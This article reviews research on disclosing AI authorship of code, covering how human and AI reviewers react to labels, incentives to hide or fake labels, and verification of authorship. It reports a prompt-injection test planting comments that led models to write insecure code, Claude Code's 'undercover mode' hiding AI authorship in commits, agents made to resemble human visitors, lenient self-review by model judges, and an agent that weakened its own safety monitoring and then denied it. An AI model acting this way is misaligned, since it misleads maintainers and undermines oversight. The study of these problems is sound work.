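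This doesn't prove that using AI removes the penalty, because people who distrust AI are less likely to adopt it. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people with favourable attitudes to technology. In an article for the University of Arizona, they write that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads.

The effect of a label may also depend on whether it presents AI as a tool or as the author. The engineers at Microsoft read about a colleague who had used AI and remained responsible for the code, whereas Huang and colleagues' students saw work presented as a machine's alone. That could explain why only the students became less willing to accept the work. But Butler and colleagues note that people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted an AI system that did a task alone more than a person who disclosed using AI for the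 same task.

The highlighted block at Chalmers was also harder to miss than the sentence at Microsoft, which was easy to skip. A "Co-authored-by" trailer is more like the Microsoft sentence, so a project probably can't rely on a trailer to make reviewers slow down for AI-made code.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A reviewer can spend longer on code and still give it the same rating. Butler and colleagues mention a similar result by Yabesi and colleagues, whose student reviewers spent different amounts of time on a pull request depending on the author's seniority but did not rate the code differently.

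### Do reviewers find more bugs?

The main reason to review AI-made work more closely is to catch more of its defects, but none of these experiments establishes that a label helps reviewers do so. Butler and colleagues used planted bugs in three of their four pieces of code but report ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs people found. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but deliberately didn't measure whether participants spotted them. Bertram and colleagues' accuracy comparison is the closest to a direct test, but it involved ten students and an older kind of repair tool.

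*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that scepticism about AI code makes reviews deeper, and therefore slower but more effective. The Chalmers experiment supports the claim that reviews are slower. For effectiveness, Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. That correlation is weak evidence, because someone who has just spotted a bug will probably keep looking at it.

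Labels could also do harm if reviewers check unlabelled code less carefully, because so much AI-made code has no label. Testing this would require comparing how people review unlabelled code when they do and don't expect AI-made work to be labelled. The Chalmers experiment doesn't allow that comparison, because the researchers told all participants that AI-generated code had to be labelled. Khojah and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing labelled code changed how long people spent on later files, which is mildly reassuring. But each session lasted only an hour, and a habit of trusting unlabelled code might take months to develop.

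The Microsoft experiment doesn't answer the question either, because it compared an AI label with an explicit statement that no AI was used. Most real changes without an AI label carry no statement about AI use.

### Reviews of real pull requests

On GitHub, reviewers treat different kinds of AI-made pull request so differently that it is hard to find a single "AI effect". *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests from the AIDev dataset with 174,567 human ones from the same repositories and period. It separated agents' pull requests submitted through a bot account from those submitted through a person's account. The percentages below cover pull requests closed by the time of the study, and "outside feedback" means a comment or review by a person other than the submitter.

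| | Agent, bot account | Agent, person's account | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 55.3% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| Merged ones with no outside feedback | 1.7% | 79.0% | 19.8% |

People commented on nearly all the merged pull requests from bot accounts, but on only about a fifth of those that a person had submitted with an agent's help. Greater scrutiny of AI-made work doesn't explain this on its own, because both agent groups would then have received more feedback than the human group. The difference may have little to do with attitudes to AI. A bot can't take responsibility for a change, so somebody else has to look at it, whereas a developer with permission to merge can approve their own agent's work without waiting for anyone.

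Maintainers merged pull requests fastest when they were AI-assisted and came from people who had no code in the project before its first agent pull request. These took an average of 0.18 days, or about four hours, compared with 3.68 days for human-only pull requests from similar contributors. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers give agents easier tasks, but they did not analyse the tasks. Busy maintainers may also have missed inconspicuous labels, such as Codex's branch names, that a researcher would find. Some of the "human" pull requests were probably unlabelled agent work.

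*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other field studies. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people who comment are often steering the agent rather than reviewing the code independently. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These findings can both be true because a pull request that nobody reviews has no conversation to analyse. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more corrections.

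*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a comparison by Watanabe and colleagues of pull requests from the same people in the same projects. Maintainers merged the ones made with Claude Code less often than the human-made ones. This gap can't be explained by differences between contributors, though it could still be due to the kinds of tasks involved.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) classified the defects that human reviewers reported. "Functional" defects made up 54% of those in agent-written code and 43% of those in human-written code, while "logical" defects made up 9% and 16%, respectively. Agents may make fewer logical errors, or reviewers may miss more of them. The percentages fit either explanation because they include only reported defects.

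Farrag looked for review comments that pointed to existing code outside the change, such as a function the contributor could have reused. Such comments made up 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, and Farrag found no robust difference from human pull requests in the same repositories. At least in this respect, reviewers seem to bring similar knowledge of the project to both.

### What reviewers say they look for

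Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Only 19.2% said they apply the same entry criteria whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The extra conditions they reported mostly concern evidence and ownership. Before reviewing an AI-authored pull request in detail, 66.5% want it to pass automated tests, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 13.4% said they leave such pull requests until last. The most common reason for postponing or skipping one was a vague description that seemed AI-generated (64.9%).

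Survey respondents also rated how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation, provided the tests passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of these changes.

| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring meant to preserve behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
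| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Authorship made the biggest difference for restructuring, where tests can pass even though the code's behaviour has changed in a way they don't cover. For security-sensitive code, almost everybody wanted an explanation anyway, so an AI label could add little. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

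People may also not review real changes the way they say they would review hypothetical ones. In the Chalmers study, participants who believed they had read labelled code more thoroughly showed no such change in their eye movements. Butler and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the picture of a pull request's author but only 2% reported doing so. The survey is therefore better evidence of the standards reviewers think they should apply than of how they respond to a label.

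It does suggest one way in which labelled work could get less effort. Many respondents saw review as an exchange, and 57.0% of the 128 usable answers on this subject described putting in more time when the contributor had visibly done the same. In 45.3%, respondents said that code with little visible human work puts them in something like an auditing role, where they check whether it is safe to merge but put less effort into explaining and teaching. That might be a sensible way to save time, since there may be nobody to teach. But a project can't assume that an AI label will make reviewers give the work more attention.

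Some respondents do use information about how AI was used to direct their effort. One asks contributors which parts AI generated and which they edited by hand, because the answer "helps me decide where to focus the review". A yes-or-no label does not provide that detail. Rahman and colleagues consider disclosure alone too weak and propose that contributors also record what they revised, which checks they ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code.

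## How do AI reviewers and platform rules treat labelled work?

The first reviewer of a change is often another AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Among agents' pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% had reviews only from AI tools, 34.3% from both AI and people, and 8.1% only from people. Among people's pull requests with a recorded review, 52.9% had only AI reviews.

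AI review is much less common across GitHub as a whole. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-authored pull requests and found a recognisable AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The true number must be higher, because some AI reviewers leave no signature. In 208,145 cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it.

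An AI reviewer might favour work in its own style, be more lenient towards work it produced earlier in the same conversation, or react to a label that names the author. A project can remove the label, but the other two influences may remain.

### Same text, different name

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four without AI and changed only the filename, which named a person, a chatbot or nobody. Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times. A second experiment used 90 texts written by AI models. The table shows average differences in points.

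| Judge | AI name against a human name or none, human-written texts | AI name against a human name, AI-written texts | Own family's texts, no name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.11 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.55 |

The average effect of a name was small, but it could be much larger for a single document. For one document, Claude Sonnet's average rating differed by 0.85 points between the most and least favourable filenames. Less than a fifth of the label-related variation in Sonnet's scores came from a constant preference, and the rest changed from text to text. A project therefore couldn't correct the scores by adding a fixed amount to everything with an AI label.

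In a small follow-up with one document, the effect of putting Claude's name in the filename also depended on how Claude received the filename. The name raised the average rating Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened the document as an uploaded file.

Other experiments found effects ranging from negligible to very large. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attributing a statement to a person or an AI changed models' agreement with it by less than 1%, in different directions for different models. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that presenting AI-written literary passages as human-written made people choose them more often, by 13.7 percentage points, and 13 AI models by 34.3 points. Literary style has no correct answer, which probably gives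 labels more influence.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of 20 plot elements labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". The judges or other models had picked the elements from a fixed list, so writing style couldn't reveal who had chosen them. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. In a follow-up with research proposals, it raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A label can therefore change which qualities a model criticises as well as the overall score it gives.

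### Labels on code

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked three models to pick the better answer in each of 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks. One answer in each pair was correct. They then added notes about where the answers came from. For the strongest judge, an OpenAI GPT model, they reported results only with the correct answer shown first.

When a note credited the correct answer to "the well-known model 'AlphaCode2'" and the other answer to an anonymous system, the GPT judge's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5% for writing code and from 82.9% to 86.3% for repairing it, but fell from 77.5% to 62.5% for unit tests. The same label apparently made the judge more likely to choose an answer in the first two tasks and less likely to choose it in the third. Crediting the correct answer to the judge's own model family changed accuracy by three percentage points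 or less.

Notes about quality could have much stronger effects than names. In one condition, a note described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness". Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, chose the right solution to code-writing tasks 86.9% of the time when the note was attached to that solution and 16.8% of the time when it was attached to the wrong one. Without notes, the corresponding figures were 61.0% and 44.3%. The GPT judge's accuracy also rose, to 89.2%, when the note was attached to the correct answer. Disclosures often combine an admission that AI wrote the code with an assurance that a person checked it. An AI reviewer might respond more to the assurance than to the admission, though these experiments didn't test that wording.

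None of these studies gave an AI reviewer the same pull request twice, presented once as a person's work and once as an agent's. A project would need that comparison before deciding whether AI reviewers should see its labels. The existing results suggest that a label can change the verdict, but they don't show that an "AI" label makes a model check code more carefully.

### Can a model recognise its own code?

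Two of the three judges in Popov's second experiment favoured their own model family's texts even without a label. The last column of the table shows how each judge scored its own family's texts, adjusted for the judge's strictness and how well each family wrote. For GPT and Gemini, this preference was larger than the average effect of a name.

However, models seem poor at recognising their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written the solution. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a model's own solutions and other models' solutions, was between 49% and 58%. Guessing would score 50%.

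When asked to pick their own solution from a pair, most models usually chose the longer, better documented one. Claude Haiku was right 84% of the time when the other solution came from DeepSeek, which writes short solutions, but only 32% of the time when it came from GPT-5, which documents its code heavily. A model that writes long, well-documented code can therefore appear to recognise its own work when it is only picking the longer, better documented solution.

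Some apparent self-preference also reflects real differences in quality. In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test, the model Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above other models' selections, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. No overall self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They cite *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling which answer is better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference when four models revised their own drafts to meet instructions that software could check, possibly because the better answer is easier to identify in such tasks.

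The GitHub data don't show obvious favouritism either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb studied four AI products that both write and review code. Three of them left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those by other products. Leniency would lead to fewer comments, but a minority of pull requests with many comments account for most of the difference, and the researchers didn't match the changes for size or difficulty.

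### Reviewing work in the same conversation

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from models that review something they have just made. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code fixes and then rate those same fixes, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

In a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working from faulty fixes almost perfectly (ROC AUC 0.99). The ROC AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix in a follow-up turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The model mostly inflated its ratings of faulty fixes. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when it reviewed its own earlier output in the same conversation.

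Explicit labels had much less influence. When Khullar and colleagues told a model in a new conversation either that it had written the code or that another model had, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. This is fairly easy to reconcile with Chae and colleagues' result, because half a point is 5% of that scale's range, while their 0.43 points are about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7. Story elements are also more a matter of taste than security flaws are.

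The leniency was usually much weaker when the researchers presented another model's code in the conversation as the reviewing model's own. A developer who tests an AI reviewer only on stored examples could therefore miss it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from starting a new conversation. Across 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, the reviewing model's F1 was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that chance could explain. Song measured whether the reviewer found particular errors, while Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, so both results could be right. But Song's evidence is weaker, because the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output and the reviewer in the new conversation couldn't see the original request.

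### What hiding the label does

Popov suggests removing the author's name before an AI reviewer sees the work. This prevents a reaction to the name if the project also removes it from places such as account details, branch names and links to agent sessions. Removing the name can still affect the score, because Popov found that files with no name often scored lower than files with a person's name.

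Clues in the work itself are harder to remove. Barkhordar and Thapa deleted comments, documentation and type annotations from the code, standardised its formatting and renamed local variables. The programs passed their tests as often as before. Ten of twelve attribution tests then gave results no better than chance, and Claude Haiku's preference for its own code disappeared. But a classifier trained for the purpose could still tell most of the pairs apart. Similarly, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that small wording changes in text reduce self-preference but can't eliminate it, because a model can still favour an answer that shares its opinions.

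Stripping code in this way also makes review less effective. Comments explain what the code is supposed to do, and a misleading comment is itself a defect, which a reviewer can't catch once it has been removed. A project could avoid this by running one review on the stripped code and another on the original.

AI reviewers can accept many wrong fixes even when the author is hidden. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 anonymised fixes written by agents, 55 of which were wrong. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong fixes, depending on the model and its effort setting. More effort reduced the errors, from 67% to 45% for the largest model. These rates may overstate the models' errors, because in 32 of the 55 cases the original request may not have required the behaviour that the fix got wrong. The experiment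 had no labelled version for comparison, so it can't show whether anonymity helped.

Software that assigns reviewers can still use the label, even if the reviewer never sees it. If a trailer shows which model wrote a change, the software can assign the review to a different model, or at least to the same model in a new conversation. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that wrote the work and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

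### When the rules depend on the account

Platform rules apply based on which account submits the work, without judging the work itself. When GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent in May 2025, the developer who had given Copilot a task could not provide a required approval for the resulting pull request, and automated workflows, such as tests, did not start until a person with write access allowed them. GitHub can change these rules or let projects relax them, so maintainers should check which settings apply to their repository.

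The restriction on approvals stops a developer from asking Copilot for a change and then approving it alone. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but that rule doesn't cover this case, because Copilot's account is the author of any pull request that Copilot opens. The restriction on workflows is a security measure, because running the tests would otherwise execute new code, possibly with access to passwords or publishing keys, before anybody had read it.

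When a developer runs an agent on their own computer and submits its work from their own account, GitHub treats the pull request as the developer's. They still can't approve it, so a project that requires an approval will involve a second person. But if the developer has write access, the tests normally start without anyone's permission. The code and the risk of running it could be the same as if the agent had submitted the work from a bot account.

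A lot of agents' work probably reaches GitHub this way. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb began with 4.56 million pull requests that seemed to come from agents. For about 1.7 million of them, the only evidence was the branch name, such as one beginning with "codex/". Some of these must be false matches, because anyone can choose such a name. But a rule that looks for known agent accounts would miss all the pull requests in this group that did come from agents.

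Submitting from a personal account also makes it easy to merge an agent's work without involving a second person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that, among merged pull requests, the same account had opened and merged 77.5% of those by agents and 57.6% of those by humans. About 65% of the agent pull requests in the sample came from Codex, which normally works through the developer's account.

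Even the 77.5% may understate how often one person controls the whole process. If a developer asks a bot for a change and then merges it, the record shows two accounts although only one person was involved. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all merged pull requests from bot accounts had feedback from someone other than the submitter, but here too, that person could be the developer who started the agent.

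Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that projects using agents require approval from a third party. If a project required this for every change, and didn't count the person who started the agent as a third party, it wouldn't matter which account submitted the work. But every change would then need a second person's time, which projects hope to save by routing oversight.

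## Who gains by withholding, removing or faking a label?

When a label leads to extra review, the person who decides whether to attach it usually bears some of the cost. A contributor who has used AI can weigh the cost of saying so against the risk of keeping quiet. In a simple model of that choice, the contributor gains by disclosing if

D < q × P + H

D is the expected harm to the contributor from disclosing AI use, including delay, a higher chance of rejection and lost credit. q is the chance that somebody catches undisclosed AI use, and P is the penalty if they do. H is how much the contributor would give up to be honest.

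Suppose a project reviews labelled changes more closely, and a developer has spent ten hours on a change with an agent's help. The extra review would mean two hours of answering questions. It would also raise the chance of rejection by ten percentage points, an average loss of another hour, so D is three hours. If maintainers catch undisclosed AI use, they reject the change and block the developer for a while, a total loss of 20 hours. But they catch only one case in 20, so the expected penalty is one hour. The developer gains by disclosing only if they value honesty at more than two hours.

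The extra review penalizes honesty, because if two developers submit identical AI-made changes, only the one who discloses the AI use gets it. If worried maintainers double the extra review, D rises to six hours, and developers have to value honesty at more than five hours for labelling to be worthwhile. Fewer people will then label their work, and more AI-made changes will get the lighter review meant for human-written changes.

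Maintainers could raise the penalty instead. At the same detection rate, the penalty would have to reach 60 hours for a developer who didn't care about honesty to break even by disclosing. But a severe penalty needs good evidence, and even the best code detector Horikawa and colleagues tested was wrong about most of the commits it flagged. A project that acted only on convincing evidence would accuse fewer innocent people but also catch fewer of those who hid their AI use.

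Penalizing flagged work could even lead people to label human work as AI-made. That detector flagged about 6.3% of human commits. With a penalty of 50 hours, a developer who used no AI would lose an expected 3.15 hours by submitting without a label, compared with three hours by falsely declaring AI use.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) analyses a similar choice for platforms that host creators' work. Creators can avoid AI, use it openly or hide their use of it, and the platform sets the penalty for concealment. Depending on conditions, the platform does best with either a high penalty or an intermediate one, which deters some less credible creators without driving away valuable AI-made content. Penalties can also backfire, because each exposure lowers the audience's trust and the value of the work. Open-source maintainers aren't maximising profit, but they face much the same trade-off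 if they want good AI-assisted contributions.

### Bans and rejection on suspicion

In a project that bans AI code, an honest label guarantees rejection, so D, the loss from disclosing, is the whole value of the contribution. If rejection is also the only penalty for concealment, concealing always gives a better chance of acceptance than disclosing. Some people will still obey the ban, out of respect for the project or because they fear something worse than rejection. But those who break it have no reason to say so, and maintainers can't infer from a lack of labels that they receive no AI code.

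The penalties in written policies are often mild. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated submissions. Closing the pull request made up 48.4% of them, and banning or blocking the user 20.8%. A ban is a serious loss for a regular contributor but matters little to somebody who never planned to return. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, go further and keep a public list of people who submit bad AI contributions, which other projects can consult. But these measures mostly target poor work, so a person who conceals AI use in a competent change may risk little.

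Some projects ban AI-generated contributions for reasons unrelated to code quality. *You can contribute if you* (2026) collects the reasons projects give. The maintainers of postmarketOS, an operating system for phones, object to the working conditions, unlicensed training material and energy use behind AI models. More thorough testing can't answer these objections, so a contributor gains nothing by disclosing AI use. OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, has a narrower ban. Contributors may use AI privately to understand, debug and review code but may not submit what it generates, and usually only the contributor knows whether they complied.

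The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, permit AI and try to make disclosure the safer choice. Contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request description. The maintainers promise "no penalty for using AI tools" but warn that they will reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. In the model's terms, D is close to zero, and q depends on suspicion, which requires much less evidence than proof.

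That gives AI users a strong reason to disclose. It also gives people who used no AI a reason to say they did, if their code might look AI-generated. They can't easily dispel suspicion by denying it, but they can avoid the problem with a false admission. Deno's rule could therefore produce many labels that are poor evidence of who wrote the code. Hora and colleagues quote the rule but did not measure its effects.

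A promise of no penalty also depends on individual maintainers keeping it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) classified the reasons maintainers gave for closing pull requests as slop. One category, "AI fingerprint", covers pull requests in which an AI had signed a commit, a message or a piece of code. Another, "Looks AI to me", covers those for which the maintainer gave no reason except appearance. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment or review, so a contributor who had disclosed AI use couldn't tell whether the disclosure was the reason. The sample contains only pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, so it can't show how much a label raises the risk of rejection.

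On average, a label may do a developer little harm. Kraishan found that commits with explicit credit to AI drew slightly more questions and comments (Kraishan's "scrutiny tax"), but no strong hostility. In some settings, explicit credit seemed to reassure people and reduce the questions. Kraishan compared explicit credit only with vague credit, so the study doesn't measure what a developer gains by saying nothing.

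### Developers' reasons for not declaring

Most of the developers who told Kashif and colleagues why they don't declare AI-generated code did not describe this as hiding anything. Of the 111 people surveyed, 13 said they change the code so much that it becomes their own. Another 13 saw no need to declare it and compared AI with documentation, a programming forum or a spell checker. Six gave other reasons, such as laziness, no requirement to declare it, or an employer that discourages AI-generated code, and none of the survey's categories was fear of closer review.

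People may be reluctant to admit such a fear, and the survey was about code comments, which rarely trigger extra review. Even so, the answers point to a weakness in the simple model. H is zero for a perfectly honest developer who doesn't think silence is misleading. A clearer definition of what counts as AI use could change that person's behaviour more than a heavier penalty would.

Some developers worry about their reputation. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 developers whether they would share their conversations with AI assistants, and 68% said yes. The rest mentioned stigma, appearing incompetent, giving reviewers more to read, and exposing ideas to competitors or AI companies. The researchers recruited from projects whose public files already included such conversations, and only 4.2% of the people they invited replied, so developers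 in general are probably less willing to share.

A conversation log reveals much more than a yes-or-no label, so contributors have more to lose by disclosing when a project asks for one. Yang and colleagues report that a few projects request prompts or records of AI interactions. They also note that contributors may worry about being treated differently, and that many projects try to reassure them by saying they don't intend to police tools.

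### Claude Code's "undercover mode"

Toolmakers have an interest in labels because a credit line on a commit advertises the tool. Hora and colleagues report that the Linux kernel's policy no longer requires contributors to name the model, in order to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". An accident at Anthropic showed that a company may also have reasons to keep its name off a commit.

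At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly published the readable source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines. Kim (2026), an independent developer who read it, found a file of about 90 lines that set up an "undercover mode" for work outside Anthropic's internal repositories. In this mode, the model was never to mention internal codenames, Slack channels, repository names or the phrase "Claude Code". *Inside Claude Code*, a news report on the leak, describes the resulting commits as having no signature or other sign of the agent. The public version left the mode out, so it affected only Anthropic's staff, who could force it on but not off.

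According to a comment in the file, it "guards against model codename leaks." Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes it as a way to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information when staff contribute to public projects. *Inside Claude Code* suggests it may also have let Anthropic test unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing them.

Kim thinks hiding codenames is reasonable but objects to having an AI "actively pretend to be human". Maintainers would have received changes from Anthropic employees with nothing to indicate that AI had written them. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

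The mode hid more than its stated purpose required. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that Claude Code's usual trailer includes the model's name. An employee trying out an unreleased model could therefore have revealed that name with every commit. But a line reading "AI-assisted" would have protected the codename and still told maintainers that AI was used. Without that line, some maintainers who knew where the contributor worked might still have guessed, but a routing rule that searches for trailers would have found nothing.

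The leaked code doesn't show how often employees worked in this mode, or whether any of them disclosed AI use in their own words. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* collected nearly 7.8 million commits by assuming that Claude Code adds its trailer to every commit it produces. Undercover mode was one exception, and the ordinary setting that turns the trailer off is another, probably far more common.

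### Do agents identify themselves?

Some projects now ask the agent to fill in the label. The shap project, which maintains a library for explaining machine-learning predictions, provides an instruction file that has Claude record its own part in the work as "autonomous", "assisted" or "advised". This saves the contributor effort and removes the temptation to leave something out. But the record is reliable only if the agent follows the instruction and describes its role correctly, and the contributor doesn't alter or remove what it wrote.

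Agents elsewhere do not yet normally identify themselves. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Most did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI. The public documentation for 21 of them described no default way for the agent to identify itself to the websites and services it dealt with. At least six were designed to resemble human visitors. Amazon threatened legal action over one agent in the index, Perplexity's Comet browser, for failing to identify itself on Amazon's services. Only three agents supported watermarks on the media they generated, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

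Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented default might still identify itself in practice. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some errors may remain. The index also leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, although it includes Claude Code. Its counts don't measure a disclosure rate for pull requests, but they do show that a maintainer shouldn't assume an unfamiliar agent will identify itself.

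Asking an agent afterwards what it did is also an unreliable check. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

### Borrowing a trusted name

People have more reason to fake a label when it earns trust or faster handling. Terraform offers faster handling to agents that identify themselves, so an impatient person could claim to be an agent. Faking a label could do more harm when projects already trust the bot being imitated. If a project automatically merges routine updates from a well-known maintenance bot once the tests pass, an attacker would gain more by passing off a malicious change as the bot's than by submitting it as a stranger.

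A rule that reduces scrutiny needs much better proof of identity than a rule that increases it. If an "AI" label can only lead to closer review, an attacker has no reason to fake it, and an ordinary text label may be good enough. But if a particular bot's name can get a change merged unread, the project has to be sure the bot sent the change.

DataDome found that 80% of AI agents visiting websites don't use a verifiable form of identification. They state their name in a line of text, which another program could copy. A commit trailer has the same weakness. The exact percentage deserves some caution because DataDome sells protection against bots and profits from concern about this problem.

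Criminals already exploit the names of AI tools. Within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak, according to Trend Micro, attackers were offering malware on GitHub as the "leaked" program. The same operation had been running since at least February 2026 and had used the names of more than 25 software products. Trend Micro's researchers found 38 differently branded downloads that all led to the same malicious program. They also checked 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two were distributing malware. These attackers were deceiving people who download software rather than reviewers, but like anyone who fakes a provenance label, they relied on a familiar name being easy to copy.

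### Norms, rewards and marking laws

Some developers label AI-generated code because the label helps them. In Kashif and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for declaring it, given by 43 of the 111 respondents, was to keep track of the code for later review and debugging. One explained that if a problem appears later, the declaration marks "an area of code that is worth checking first". Another 23 mentioned transparency, accountability or ethics. For the first group, the practical benefit offsets part of D, at least when the person who writes the code also has to maintain it, but a one-time contributor doesn't get that benefit.

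Norms can also make disclosure easier. The developers who answered Fang and colleagues strongly agreed that open-source communities need clearer guidelines on disclosure. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, call AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and say they want transparency so that reviewers know what to look for. Contributors also have a selfish reason to disclose, because people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments were trusted less when their AI use was exposed than when they disclosed it. But asking for labels doesn't produce many on its own, as Li and colleagues found in mainstream scientific Python projects.

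Rewards would avoid the false accusations that come with penalties. In the earlier example, a project could close the two-hour gap by saving disclosers two hours, perhaps with a guaranteed quick response. But a project that routes by label does so to give AI-made work more scrutiny, which takes time. It could answer labelled changes sooner and still review them more closely only if its maintainers had enough time.

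Marking laws put much of the duty to label output on the companies that provide AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, though providers of systems already on the market got a few more months to comply. It doesn't apply where the AI only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged.

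A separate duty in Article 50 covers organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper that meets both conditions can publish AI-written articles without a visible label. Readers who see no label can therefore conclude only that a person wrote the article or should have reviewed it.

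China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover platforms and users as well as AI providers. Providers must add visible labels in specified situations and put hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for those labels, and users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. A user can ask a provider for output without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

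Neither law lists source code as a kind of content. Even if regulators treat code as text, a provider's duty to mark its output doesn't require developers to keep a trailer on a commit, and code has little room for a watermark. The laws may make AI-written articles easier to recognise, but maintainers still depend on the tools' default settings and on contributors choosing not to change them.

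## Can authorship be recorded in a way that others can check?

An ordinary commit trailer is editable text, so it doesn't prove who wrote the commit, and adding more detail doesn't fix this. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* proposes extra lines for the tool, the model, the prompts and the number of tokens. These would be useful to a reviewer who trusts the contributor, but a contributor who deletes a co-author line can just as easily delete these lines or fill them in wrongly.

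The author's name on a commit is no more reliable, because Git takes it from a setting on the committer's computer without checking it. GitHub acknowledges that the name "can easily be spoofed". A blogger, safnet (2025), put the name of Copilot's coding agent on their own commit, and the resulting pull request looked like the agent's work. The lack of a GitHub "Verified" badge didn't expose the fake, because the real agent didn't sign its commits at the time either.

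### Accounts and signatures

The account that opened a pull request is better evidence of authorship than a text label, because contributors can't edit it. If the account belongs to Copilot's cloud agent, the record shows that the agent's system submitted the pull request. Anyone relying on this record has to trust GitHub, which runs both the platform and the agent. A person's account is weaker evidence, because an agent may have submitted through it.

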